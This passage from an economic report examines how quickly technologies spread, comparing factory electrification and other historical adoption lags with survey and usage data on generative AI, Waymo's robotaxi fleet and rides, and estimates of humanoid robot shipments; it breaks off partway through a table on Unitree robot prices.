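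The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter and brighter building, and stop one for repair without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory. Owners with sound steam-powered buildings had no good reason to abandon them, so the first industries to switch were the fast-growing ones that were building new plants anyway. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened, and David linked roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

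Part of this delay was physical, because buildings last a long time and power stations had to be built before electricity became cheap. The rest would have occurred with any technology, because engineers and managers had to work out how to design a factory without shafts, and workers had to learn new jobs. A firm that buys AI software avoids most of the physical delay but little of the reorganization. Economists call the dip and later rise in measured productivity that results from such reorganization a J-curve. How long reorganization takes is uncertain, and one episode can't settle it. WIPO suggests that AI models may themselves speed up the spread of technologies by making it cheaper to find technical information and adapt it to a user's needs, a kind of help that factory owners could not buy in 1900.

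### Do digital technologies spread faster because they are digital?

Lags have fallen steadily, and the newest technologies on the list are mostly digital. A fair test of whether digital technologies spread faster because they consist of bits therefore has to allow for the general speeding up. The last column below shows the typical lag for each technology's year of invention, calculated from WIPO's trend.

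| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag (years) | Lag implied by the trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 66 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 42 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 38 |
| Oxygen steel furnaces | 1950 | 14 | 18 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 18 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 13 |
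| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 10 |

Mobile phones and personal computers arrived about when the trend predicts for technologies invented in 1973. A new kind of steel furnace, a technology very unlike software, arrived slightly earlier than its trend predicts. The comparison is rough, because the digital technologies themselves helped pull the trend toward earlier arrival and the furnace estimate covers only 35 countries. But if being digital were a large advantage in itself, phones and computers should have arrived well ahead of the trend.

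The telephone carries only information, but it took longer to spread than the car because it needed wires to every town and telephone exchanges.

The mobile phone also complicates the simple version of the claim, because it is a manufactured object that every user needs, and factories have made billions of them. A manufactured product can spread quickly when it is cheap compared with people's incomes, does many jobs and works out of the box. One mast also serves thousands of phones. The warehouse robot priced earlier at $50,000 has none of these advantages, since it does one kind of work and somebody has to install it. A robot that cost as little as a phone would have some of them.

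Household appliances offer a cleaner test because all of them are machines. The marketing scholar Christophe Van den Bulte studied 31 electrical products, from refrigerators to personal computers, that American households began to buy between 1923 and 1996. According to WIPO's summary, a product in the middle of the century could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s this time had roughly halved, which means that Griliches's b had roughly doubled. Van den Bulte attributed the change to higher incomes, steadier employment, changes in where and how people lived, and the products themselves, some of which could use existing infrastructure, such as broadcasting networks for televisions. Very little of this has to do with software. The study covers one rich country and leaves out products that never caught on, but it shows that machines alone can spread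 much faster as buyers get richer.

The internet and 4G did spread faster than the trend. Early internet users dialled in over telephone lines already in their homes, and 4G operators could add equipment to networks that already had masts and paying customers. ChatGPT needed even less new infrastructure, and people in almost every country tried it within days of its release in November 2022. In all three cases, somebody had already paid for most of the physical infrastructure.

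WIPO treats electric cars as an exception to the trend and attributes their slow spread to the need for charging stations and grid capacity, and to late government incentives. The explanation is reasonable, but the 37-year lag is poor evidence for it. WIPO measures the lag from 1973, when General Motors showed a prototype of a small city car, and its counts of electric cars in each country begin in 2010, exactly 37 years later. The estimates for individual countries nearly all fall between 33 and 40 years. Measuring from the 1890s, when electric cars were also on sale, would make the lag more than a century, while measuring from the first mass-produced models with lithium-ion batteries would cut it to a few years. Better batteries may have mattered as much as charging stations, and the lag can't separate their effects.

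None of the 31 technologies is software. The digital entries are devices, networks and counts of people connected to them, so the record shows how long it took to build the things that AI software now runs on. It offers decent support for the view that a technology spreads quickly when it can use what is already in place, and much weaker support for the view that goods spread faster because they are digital. By the same reasoning, robotaxis should spread more easily than the first cars did because the roads already exist, but factories still have to build the vehicles.

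### Survivors, invention dates and the trouble with S-curves

Every technology in these studies succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose ones that both rich and poor countries had adopted widely, and they acknowledge that their analysis treats these as representative of all the inventions of the period. Most countries never adopted supersonic airliners or the many gadgets that failed, so these have no adoption lag to measure there. The record can therefore suggest how long a useful household robot might take to spread if it succeeds, but not how likely it is to succeed.

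A second kind of selection makes recent technologies seem to spread faster. WIPO's data for 4G end in 2023, fourteen years after the first commercial network, so no country in the sample can have a lag of more than fourteen years. The telegraph's average, by contrast, includes countries that adopted it a century late. If a poor country first gets 4G in 2030, the average lag for 4G will rise.

The choice of invention date has a similar effect, because WIPO dates different technologies from different stages of development. It dates 2G, 3G and 4G from their first commercial launch, but solar power from a laboratory cell at Bell Labs in 1954, when panels were far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply. If a technology takes twenty years to go from prototype to product, dating it from the prototype will make it look slow beside one dated from its first sale. Dating chatbots from the release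 of ChatGPT and robots from the first laboratory models would produce the same distortion.

Many technologies depart from the S-curve, spreading in bursts and pauses or in successive waves as better versions replace older ones. WIPO also cites work by Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito, who found that curves measuring how much people use a technology usually aren't logistic. Even where the curve fits, it doesn't explain why a technology spread as it did. Griliches treated the curve as a "summary device" whose three numbers still needed explaining.

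Quite different processes produce the same S-shaped curve. In one theory, people adopt a technology when they hear about it from someone who already uses it, so growth depends on how many users can spread the word and how many non-users remain to hear it. In another, everybody knows about the technology from the start, but buyers value it differently, and more of them buy each year as the price falls. Demonstrations would speed up the spread of robots if the first theory holds, but only cheaper or better robots would if the second does, and an S-shaped chart of robot sales would fit both.

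The curve also forecasts poorly in the years when people most want a forecast. Two technologies could each start with 1 percent of users and have the same speed, b = 0.5, but have ceilings of 80 percent and 20 percent.

| Years after reaching 1 percent | Ceiling of 80 percent | Ceiling of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 52% | 18% |

After three years the difference is half a percentage point, which an ordinary survey could easily miss. Griliches could estimate adoption ceilings because most of the farmers he studied had nearly finished switching by then.

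## Surveys and usage data on AI software

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, is the best-documented case of AI spreading as software. OpenAI announces how many people use it, analytics companies estimate its website traffic, and economists survey people and firms about their use of it and similar tools. The resulting adoption figures range from a fifth to nearly nine tenths, mostly because they count different things.

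### ChatGPT's user numbers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT's first million users five days after its launch. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024), a World Bank study, reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 64 days, compared with nine months for TikTok and four and a half years for Facebook. The later figures in the table come from OpenAI's announcements and press reports, some of them collected in Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*.

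| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million | Users since launch |
| February 2023 | 100 million | Users, 64 days after launch |
| January 2024 | 110 million | Weekly users |
| April 2025 | 500 million | Weekly users |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Weekly users |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | Active users of all OpenAI products |
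| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users |

OpenAI's weekly users grew 4.5-fold in the fifteen months to April 2025 and about doubled in the next fifteen. It gained more users in the later period, so growth slowed only in percentage terms.

The July figure includes users of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work platform, according to an AFP story in BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, which relays company data that the news site The Information obtained, mentions a user backlash against the GPT-5 model and stronger competition. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users by then. Somebody who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini drops out of OpenAI's count but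 still uses AI, so one company's total can stall while the technology keeps spreading. Adding up the companies' totals would double-count the many people who use more than one chatbot.

OpenAI said at its developer conference on September 29 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency Prime in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The figure was still about 1.2 billion in early December, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). It seems odd that ChatGPT gained up to 200 million users in two months and then almost none in the next two. Rounding, or a change in what OpenAI counts, may explain part of the difference.

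### Where the visitors come from

To measure how quickly each country took up ChatGPT, which OpenAI's totals don't show, Liu and Wang used estimates from Semrush. The company infers website visits from browsing records, tracking codes and server logs, and assigns them to countries by internet address. In the first days, more than 70 percent of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States. The American share fell to about 25 percent within a month and was 20.6 percent by March 2024, with India next at 11 percent and Brazil at 7. By then Semrush had recorded visits from 209 of the world's 218 economies, and it had no data for the other nine.

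The American share can fall this fast even while American use rises. If visits from the United States rose from 7 million to 25 million while visits from everywhere else rose from 3 million to 75 million, the American share would drop from 70 percent to 25. The change does show that people abroad started using the product within weeks, whereas the mobile phone took an average of 14 years to reach a country. WIPO attributes the speed to the devices people already had and to free or cheap tools, which companies offered to establish themselves early.

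Liu and Wang also found that monthly visits had been flat at around 2 billion since June 2023, and suggested that the market might be reaching saturation. In an update, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) found that visits more than doubled in the year to April 2025, to 4.5 billion a month, so an S-curve fitted to the first sixteen months would have put the ceiling far too low.

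The update found a wide gap between rich and poor countries, even among people with internet access. In April 2025, 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. Among middle-income countries the share was 5.8 percent in the richer group and 4.7 percent in the poorer one, and in low-income countries it was only 0.7 percent. AI software arrived almost everywhere at once and then spread unevenly, a more extreme version of the pattern Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies.

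Semrush's estimates count a person with a phone and a laptop as two users, cover China poorly, and miss people who reach a model through another company's app. The first study warned that its figure of 500 million monthly users was probably too high.

### The Bick, Blandin and Deming surveys

Surveys avoid the problem of counting devices. Since August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked a nationally representative online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code and the like. They ask people with jobs separately about use for work and use outside work, and count anyone who says yes to either as a user. The table shows selected waves from two of their series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

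| Quarter | Any use, adults 18 to 64 | Use for work, employed adults |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

We can compare this with hybrid corn by putting the first and last figures into Griliches's formula. If everybody eventually uses generative AI, the growth rate b comes to 0.40, slightly below the rate for hybrid corn in North Dakota. At that rate, going from 1 percent to 45 percent would have taken about eleven years, but generative AI took 21 months. Early adoption was far too fast relative to later adoption for a single S-curve to fit both.

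Browsing records give lower figures than the survey. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses browsing data from American home computers and finds that 16.3 percent of households had ever opened ChatGPT by the end of 2024, up from 9.3 percent a year earlier. The data exclude phones, office computers and other chatbots, so the figure is best treated as a lower bound. A Pew Research Center survey published in June 2025 found that 34 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, whereas Bick and colleagues found that about half of working-age adults used some kind of generative AI. Pew includes people over 64 and asks about only one product, which would explain much of the difference.

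### Comparing AI with the computer and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the main paper from these surveys, compares how fast AI, the personal computer and the internet spread after the first mass-market product of each. In an early version, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC, and overall faster than either older technology. In the published version, it had spread faster than the PC at work too. Between the two versions, the estimated share of workers who had used AI for their jobs in the previous week, as of late 2024, rose from 23 to 27 percent, which was enough to change the result because the comparison at work was close.

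How fast AI appears to have spread depends on the starting date. ChatGPT is an obvious first mass-market product, but OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, in 2017. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30 percent about six months later. It compared this with an extrapolation of the trend in how fast American households adopted earlier technologies, from electricity onwards.

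| Starting date | Years to 10 percent | Years to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 4.5 | 5 |
| The transformer, 2017 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Trend for household technologies | 8 | 10.5 |

AI is ahead in every row, but only narrowly when counted from 2017. Counting from the first programs that modelled language would make it one of the slowest technologies on record, but that would be unfair, since nobody dates the PC from the first electronic computers. The 30 percent figure is also doubtful. Epoch multiplied OpenAI's worldwide user count by the American share of visits, which overstates the number of American users if Americans visit more often than other people. A figure that high would also mean that nearly all of the 34 percent in Pew's survey used ChatGPT every week.

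The economist Alan Krueger found that about 25 percent of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984 and 37 percent in 1989, three and eight years after IBM launched its PC. Use of generative AI at work reached 45 percent in 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT and about six after GPT-3, so AI is ahead of the PC counting from either release. Counting from the transformer, nine years earlier, the lead is small.

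### How much people use it

A person who has used a chatbot only a handful of times can truthfully answer yes in these surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which brings together several surveys, found that 62 percent of US respondents were using generative AI in May 2026. This is almost certainly the 61.8 percent from Bick and colleagues, rounded, so it doesn't independently confirm their result. Nearly 90 percent of users said they used generative AI every week, but only about a quarter of users, or roughly 15 percent of adults, used it every day.

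In the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent of US workers used AI in their jobs and 15 percent used it daily, according to a Gallup survey that Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. Bick and colleagues estimate that people used generative AI for 1 to 7 percent of all working hours in late 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a St. Louis Fed column, finds that more than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half. Fewer than 3 percent of individual job tasks have at least half of workers using AI for them.

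The evidence conflicts on whether users are doing more with AI over time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, shows that the share of workers using generative AI every day rose from about 9 to 12 percent in the year to November 2025. The share using it at all rose just as fast, so daily users remained about 29 percent of all users. But the web-traffic data show much heavier use per person. In the year to April 2025, the number of ChatGPT users grew by 42 percent, visits per user grew by 50 percent, and the average visit lengthened from 7 minutes to 15. Total minutes of use therefore rose to about four and a half times the earlier level, and growth in the number of users contributed the least of the three.

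A survey that asks only whether people use AI daily misses the increase when someone goes from two requests a day to twenty. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The company leaves out anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days, which raises the average a little. The amount of text models process has grown faster still. Altman said in October 2024 that it had increased 50-fold in under a year, and Epoch AI puts the increase per user at up to 20-fold, though longer answers account for some of that.

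### Why surveys of workers and of firms disagree

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and gets much lower figures than the worker surveys. At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of firms said yes. In the same months, about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, and a survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks most of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys count.

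Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 5 employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 455 employees, and 40 percent of them use it. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, 36 percent of workers use it, and 91 percent of workers are at a firm that uses it. American jobs are also concentrated in large firms. According to Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of American firms and provide 56 percent of the jobs.

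*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the Census survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Weighting therefore explains only part of the gap between 18 percent and the 78 percent reported by executives, and the rest must come from other differences. Executives may know about uses that the person who fills in the Census form doesn't, and about a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may also feel some pressure to say that their company uses AI. Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, since it originally asked about AI in "producing goods or services".

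Survey results also depend on who responds. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) compare the Census figure of about 17 percent in March 2026 with one of 88 percent from the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey's respondents are a convenience sample (whoever it could reach) that leans heavily towards large corporations.

The Census series has a break in November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". The new wording covers a firm's marketing or accounts as well as what it sells.

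| Date | Share of US firms using AI | Question asked about |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | Producing goods or services |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | Producing goods or services |
| September 2025 | about 10% | Producing goods or services |
| December 2025 | about 18% | Any business function |
| May 2026 | 19.8% | Any business function |
| July 2026 | 21.7% | Any business function |

Most of the jump in late 2025 came from the new wording. Manufacturers' reported use rose by 159 percent when the question changed, probably because many of them used AI in the office and not on the production line. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives the May figure. *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, from Poets&Quants for Undergrads, gives the July figure, which comes from an analysis by the office company WeWork. Firms have been good at predicting their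 own use a few months ahead. Around the turn of the year they expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, and it reached almost exactly that level.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Access to AI software is not what holds most firms back. Epoch AI found that developers who pay for Anthropic's models on OpenRouter move almost entirely to a new model within two months of its release.

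The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on this difference in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate inventing AI methods, developing products and using those products across the economy, each of which has its own speed limit. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it on its own patients, change who does what, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They think AI can affect the economy only as fast as people and institutions make such changes, which takes decades, as it did with factory electrification. They expect it to take longest where mistakes are dangerous. They also object to the comparison with the PC because it ignores how many hours people use each technology and how much more a PC cost.

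The uptake figures fit much of this. Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers, and its use has spread more than it has deepened. A more specific test is whether young firms, which have fewer routines to undo, use AI more than old ones, just as new factories were the first to switch to electric motors. Allen cites two studies that find younger firms are active users.

Besides slow organisations, low use may reflect a lack of suitable work. Only about 14 percent of retailers used AI in May 2026, compared with 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector, and a shop may have less for a chatbot to do. Some organisations are also moving quickly. In the Gallup survey, the share of employees who said their organisation had integrated AI rose from 41 to 47 percent in a single quarter. Executives are less optimistic about the next few years. In surveys that the Stanford monitor collected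 between May and July 2026, only 4 percent of firms, on net, expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. Adoption may take decades in hospitals but not in software companies, and four years of data is not enough to tell.

### The last mile

Firms may also be slow to adopt AI because it doesn't pay at their size. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* makes this case using computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. A general vision model is cheap, but fitting it to one firm's task takes data, engineers and testing, which cost about the same whether the system replaces one hour of work a day or a thousand.

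The article's example is a bakery with five bakers, who each cost $48,000 a year and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredient quality. Automating the checks would save about $14,400 a year, far less than a vision system costs. If the system cost, say, $200,000 a year, the bakery would need about 70 bakers to break even, which the article calls the minimum viable scale. Using 414 visual tasks from a US government database, the article estimates that only 23 percent of what employers pay for visual work goes to tasks worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If suppliers sold the same system to a whole industry, the share worth automating could rise to 88 percent. Seed companies faced a similar problem when they had to adapt hybrid corn to each region.

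About a fifth of the smallest American firms reported using AI in August 2026, compared with more than a third of the largest, according to a dashboard by Poleg that draws on the Census survey. That is much more use among very small firms than the argument about minimum viable scale implies. Chatbots get around that minimum because the user adapts them to the task. A baker with a $20 subscription can describe the problem, paste in a supplier's price list and check the answer. This takes the baker's time on every use, but it costs almost nothing to start.

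The argument holds up better for automation, which was Brookings's subject. According to Kemp, 51 percent of workers who use AI use it for writing and editing and 49 percent for search or research, but only 16 percent use it to automate a process. The uses that need no adaptation have spread furthest. Models have improved a great deal since Brookings made its estimate of 23 percent, and that figure is probably too low now, because a model that can read a photograph and follow written instructions may need much less adaptation than the systems Brookings priced.

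### What free access and existing devices explain

No study has measured how much of ChatGPT's rapid spread came from its price and how much from the phones and computers people already had, but comparisons with other products offer some evidence. Epoch AI found only two products that may have reached 100 million users faster: Threads, a social network, and Pokémon Go, a phone game whose figure counts downloads. Both were free and ran on phones people already carried, and neither owed its popularity to generative AI. This suggests that free distribution explains more of ChatGPT's rise to 100 million users than AI does. By contrast, the basic model of IBM's PC cost $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money.

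Most users still don't pay. Of the 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, about 100 million, or one in twelve, had a paid subscription. OpenAI also sells advertising, which it says helps keep the free version available. The number of users therefore depends partly on OpenAI's decision to offer a free version, and would presumably fall if OpenAI withdrew it.

Lack of devices and connections limits AI use more in some countries than in others. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) estimates that 6.5 percent of people in Bangladesh and 6.2 percent in Armenia use AI. Among people with a connection, the figure is 14.3 percent in Bangladesh and 7.8 percent in Armenia. More connections would probably bring many more AI users in Bangladesh, but most Armenians are already online and don't use AI.

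Free access and devices people already owned can explain why so many tried ChatGPT in its first months. They don't explain as well why nearly 90 percent of American users of generative AI return every week, or why visits grew longer, since people often abandon free apps.

None of this measures how much the software is worth to its users. In the data it published in June, OpenAI counted anyone who had sent at least one message in the past seven days as a weekly active user, so a person who asks for a recipe counts as much as one who writes software with it all day. Some people also use AI in place of tools that already worked. Liu and Wang found that visits to Wikipedia, Google Translate and the programmers' site Stack Overflow dropped after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Someone who switched from one of those sites gained only the difference in value between the two answers. Paying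 customers are better evidence of value because they give up money for the software, but OpenAI's 100 million includes subscriptions that companies buy for their staff, some of which may go unused.

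## Counts of robotaxis and robots in service

Robotaxi companies know how many cars they own, and California requires them to report their rides. For robots that walk and lift, the only figures are estimates of makers' shipments, which differ by a factor of two.

### Waymo's fleet

Waymo began as a project inside Google in 2009. It first opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. In May 2025 the company said it had 1,500 vehicles. By October 2026 it had about 4,000, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives a range of 4,000 to 4,500. The fleet therefore grew at a rate of about one doubling a year, the same as the hypothetical robot industry that took 14 years to build a billion machines.

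Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet much faster, to 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Collins 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*).

| Period | Cars at start | Cars at end | Cars added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 to October 2026 | 1,500 | 4,000 | about 150 |
| Mid-October to December 2026 (plan) | 4,000 | 8,000 | about 1,700 |
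| 2027 (plan) | 8,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

To meet the first target, Waymo would have to add cars about eleven times as fast as before. That is possible if it has a stock of finished vans that still need sensors, and the company said in 2025 that its plant in Mesa, Arizona, would eventually be able to equip tens of thousands of cars a year. But the figures come from unnamed people familiar with the plans, and Waymo looks much less likely to meet the December target than the one for 2027.

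Money is probably not the main obstacle to Waymo's expansion. Investors put $16 billion into the company in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion (Browning 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). Waymo borrowed another $5 billion in October, which is more than $300,000 for each of the 16,000 cars still to come, though it will spend some of the loan on other things. But borrowing for machines is expensive. The lenders charge 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina 2026). That premium costs about $260 million a year, or $13,000 for each car in a fleet of 20,000.

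### Rides, and miles with nobody aboard

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. This was its busiest month in the state so far, with 50 percent more rides than in September 2025, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, which uses data from the California Public Utilities Commission. If half of Waymo's cars were in California, each car there gave about 25 rides a day.

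According to the same data, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that is 2.2 million hours of driving, roughly what 4,400 full-time drivers would do in three months. The cars had no passengers for many of those hours, but human taxi drivers also drive empty for part of their shifts.

Waymo's cars had no rider for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. They drove 18 percent more miles than in that quarter but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or spread its cars less efficiently while it was returning to the freeways. It had stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. Rides averaged around 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000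 in September.

The waiting lists in Denver, San Diego and Tampa suggested that Waymo had too few cars, but in California over the summer it may have had too many, or had them in the wrong places. Waymo can have a shortage in one city and a surplus in another because each car serves only its own city.

Some of the cost of running the fleet also rises with every mile, with or without a rider. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. If each case took five minutes, they spent about 13,500 hours helping cars, well under 1 percent of the driving hours. Remote staff also have to be on duty when no car needs help, so the real total is higher, but staffing doesn't look like a serious limit on growth.

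### Opening in a new city

A robotaxi company needs maps, a depot and permits in each new city before its first paid ride there. It maps the city first, then tests its software with a specialist behind the wheel, and later with employees as passengers and no one behind the wheel. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

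Waymo took more than two years to open its driverless service to the public in San Francisco. Employees began riding without a driver in March 2022, the commission allowed paid driverless rides at all hours in August 2023, and the service opened to everyone in June 2024. The last step, from permit to public rides, was faster in San Diego. Hubbard reports that the commission approved an expansion covering 18 counties in mid-August 2026, and Compton dates the first public rides in San Diego to about two weeks later. Waymo had presumably finished most of the mapping and testing while it waited for the permit.

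Preparing a city delays the first ride there, but Waymo can prepare several cities at once. It served the public in five metropolitan areas in mid-2025 and in 15 by October 2026, and Herger reports that about a dozen more are in preparation, along with services in ten other countries. Permission to operate in an area is a poor guide to service there. The area that Waymo reports on in California grew from 1,796 census tracts (small districts of a few thousand people) to 6,298 after the August approval. The regulator removes the number of trips in each tract from the published data, so the public can't tell how much of that area the cars serve.

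### Updates for cars already on the road

Carmakers can roll out AI much faster when they have already sold the cars. Tesla sells a driver-assistance package called Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road. A test version ran in about 2,000 cars in autumn 2021 and 160,000 a year later. By the end of 2022 Tesla had offered it to nearly everyone in the United States and Canada who had bought the package, about 400,000 cars. The last 240,000 joined in roughly three months. In December 2023, after American safety regulators objected to how Tesla's Autopilot system checked that drivers were paying attention, the company sent a software correction over the air to about two million cars.

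Waymo took six years after its first public service to reach 4,000 cars. Tesla's software rollout took three months, but it depended on cameras and computers that Tesla had been fitting to its cars for six years, since late 2016. Old hardware also limits which updates a car can run. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company would have to replace the computers in some older cars whose owners had paid for the Full Self-Driving package.

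The updates also did less than a robotaxi does, because a driver still had to sit in the car and supervise. An owner who uses Full Self-Driving on the way to work may arrive less tired, but no driver is freed for other work. A system that needed no supervision and ran on cars already sold would be a much larger change, and it could arrive in months.

### Five counts of humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has a torso and two arms, and stands on legs or, in some counts, on wheels. At least five organisations have estimated how many of these robots makers shipped in the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global has the lowest estimate, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research, another research firm, published its count in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in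 H1 2026* (2026). Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports figures from a third, IDC. Two Chinese industry bodies give higher numbers, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

| Organisation | Robots shipped, first half of 2026 | Growth over a year | Makers included |
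|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 272% | Worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | nearly 300% | Worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 432% | Worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | not given | Chinese |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | not given | Chinese |

The three research firms disagree mainly about small companies. The next table shows each firm's total minus its figures for Agibot and Unitree, the two largest makers.

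| Maker | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint Research | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agibot | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| All others | 4,800 | 5,300 | 11,400 |

IDC has the lowest figure for Unitree but the highest total of the three, because it counts more than twice as many robots from other makers. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) reports that China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025. Most of them don't publish audited sales.

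Companies also define the product differently. Unitree's count of 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 excludes its two-armed robots on wheels, according to BriefGlance's *Unitree Claims 5,500 Humanoid Robots Shipped, Igniting Market Race*. In the same announcement, Unitree said it had mass-produced more than 6,500 that year, so counting robots made instead of robots shipped would raise the total by nearly a fifth. Its competitor UBTECH could claim first place in the world for 2025 with 1,079 sales because it counted only robots taller than 160 centimetres that are neither toys nor remote-controlled, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Morgan Stanley's forecasts exclude prototypes, trials before an order and robots that makers use themselves, as Global Times (2026) reports.

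TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites IDC for the claim that "China shipped" over 19,000 robots. This figure measures something different from the Smart Analytics Global total, though the two look alike. According to Koetsier's account of the same IDC data, Chinese makers supplied 95 percent of the world's humanoids and Chinese customers bought about 78 percent, so the 19,000 must be the robots that stayed in China.

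The committee's figure of 40,000 is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. Agibot and Unitree together shipped at most 16,700 robots by any of the three research firms' counts, so other Chinese makers would have had to ship more than 23,000, twice IDC's figure for all other makers worldwide. The committee may be counting small toy-like robots, or robots that makers have built but not sold. The committee is also an industry body, and it presented the figure at a trade conference as evidence that humanoids are now widely used. A total between 19,000 and 25,000 is a safer estimate.

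All the firms report that shipments roughly quadrupled or quintupled in a year, and their growth rates imply that between 4,700 and 5,500 robots shipped in the first half of 2025. Koetsier reports in *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months* that Agibot took two years to ship its first 1,000 humanoids, one more to reach 5,000, and three months to ship another 5,000.

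### Falling prices

The average price of a humanoid robot fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, according to IDC. *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (China Daily, 2026) reports a longer price series for one company, Unitree, from its share prospectus.

| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | First three quarters of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
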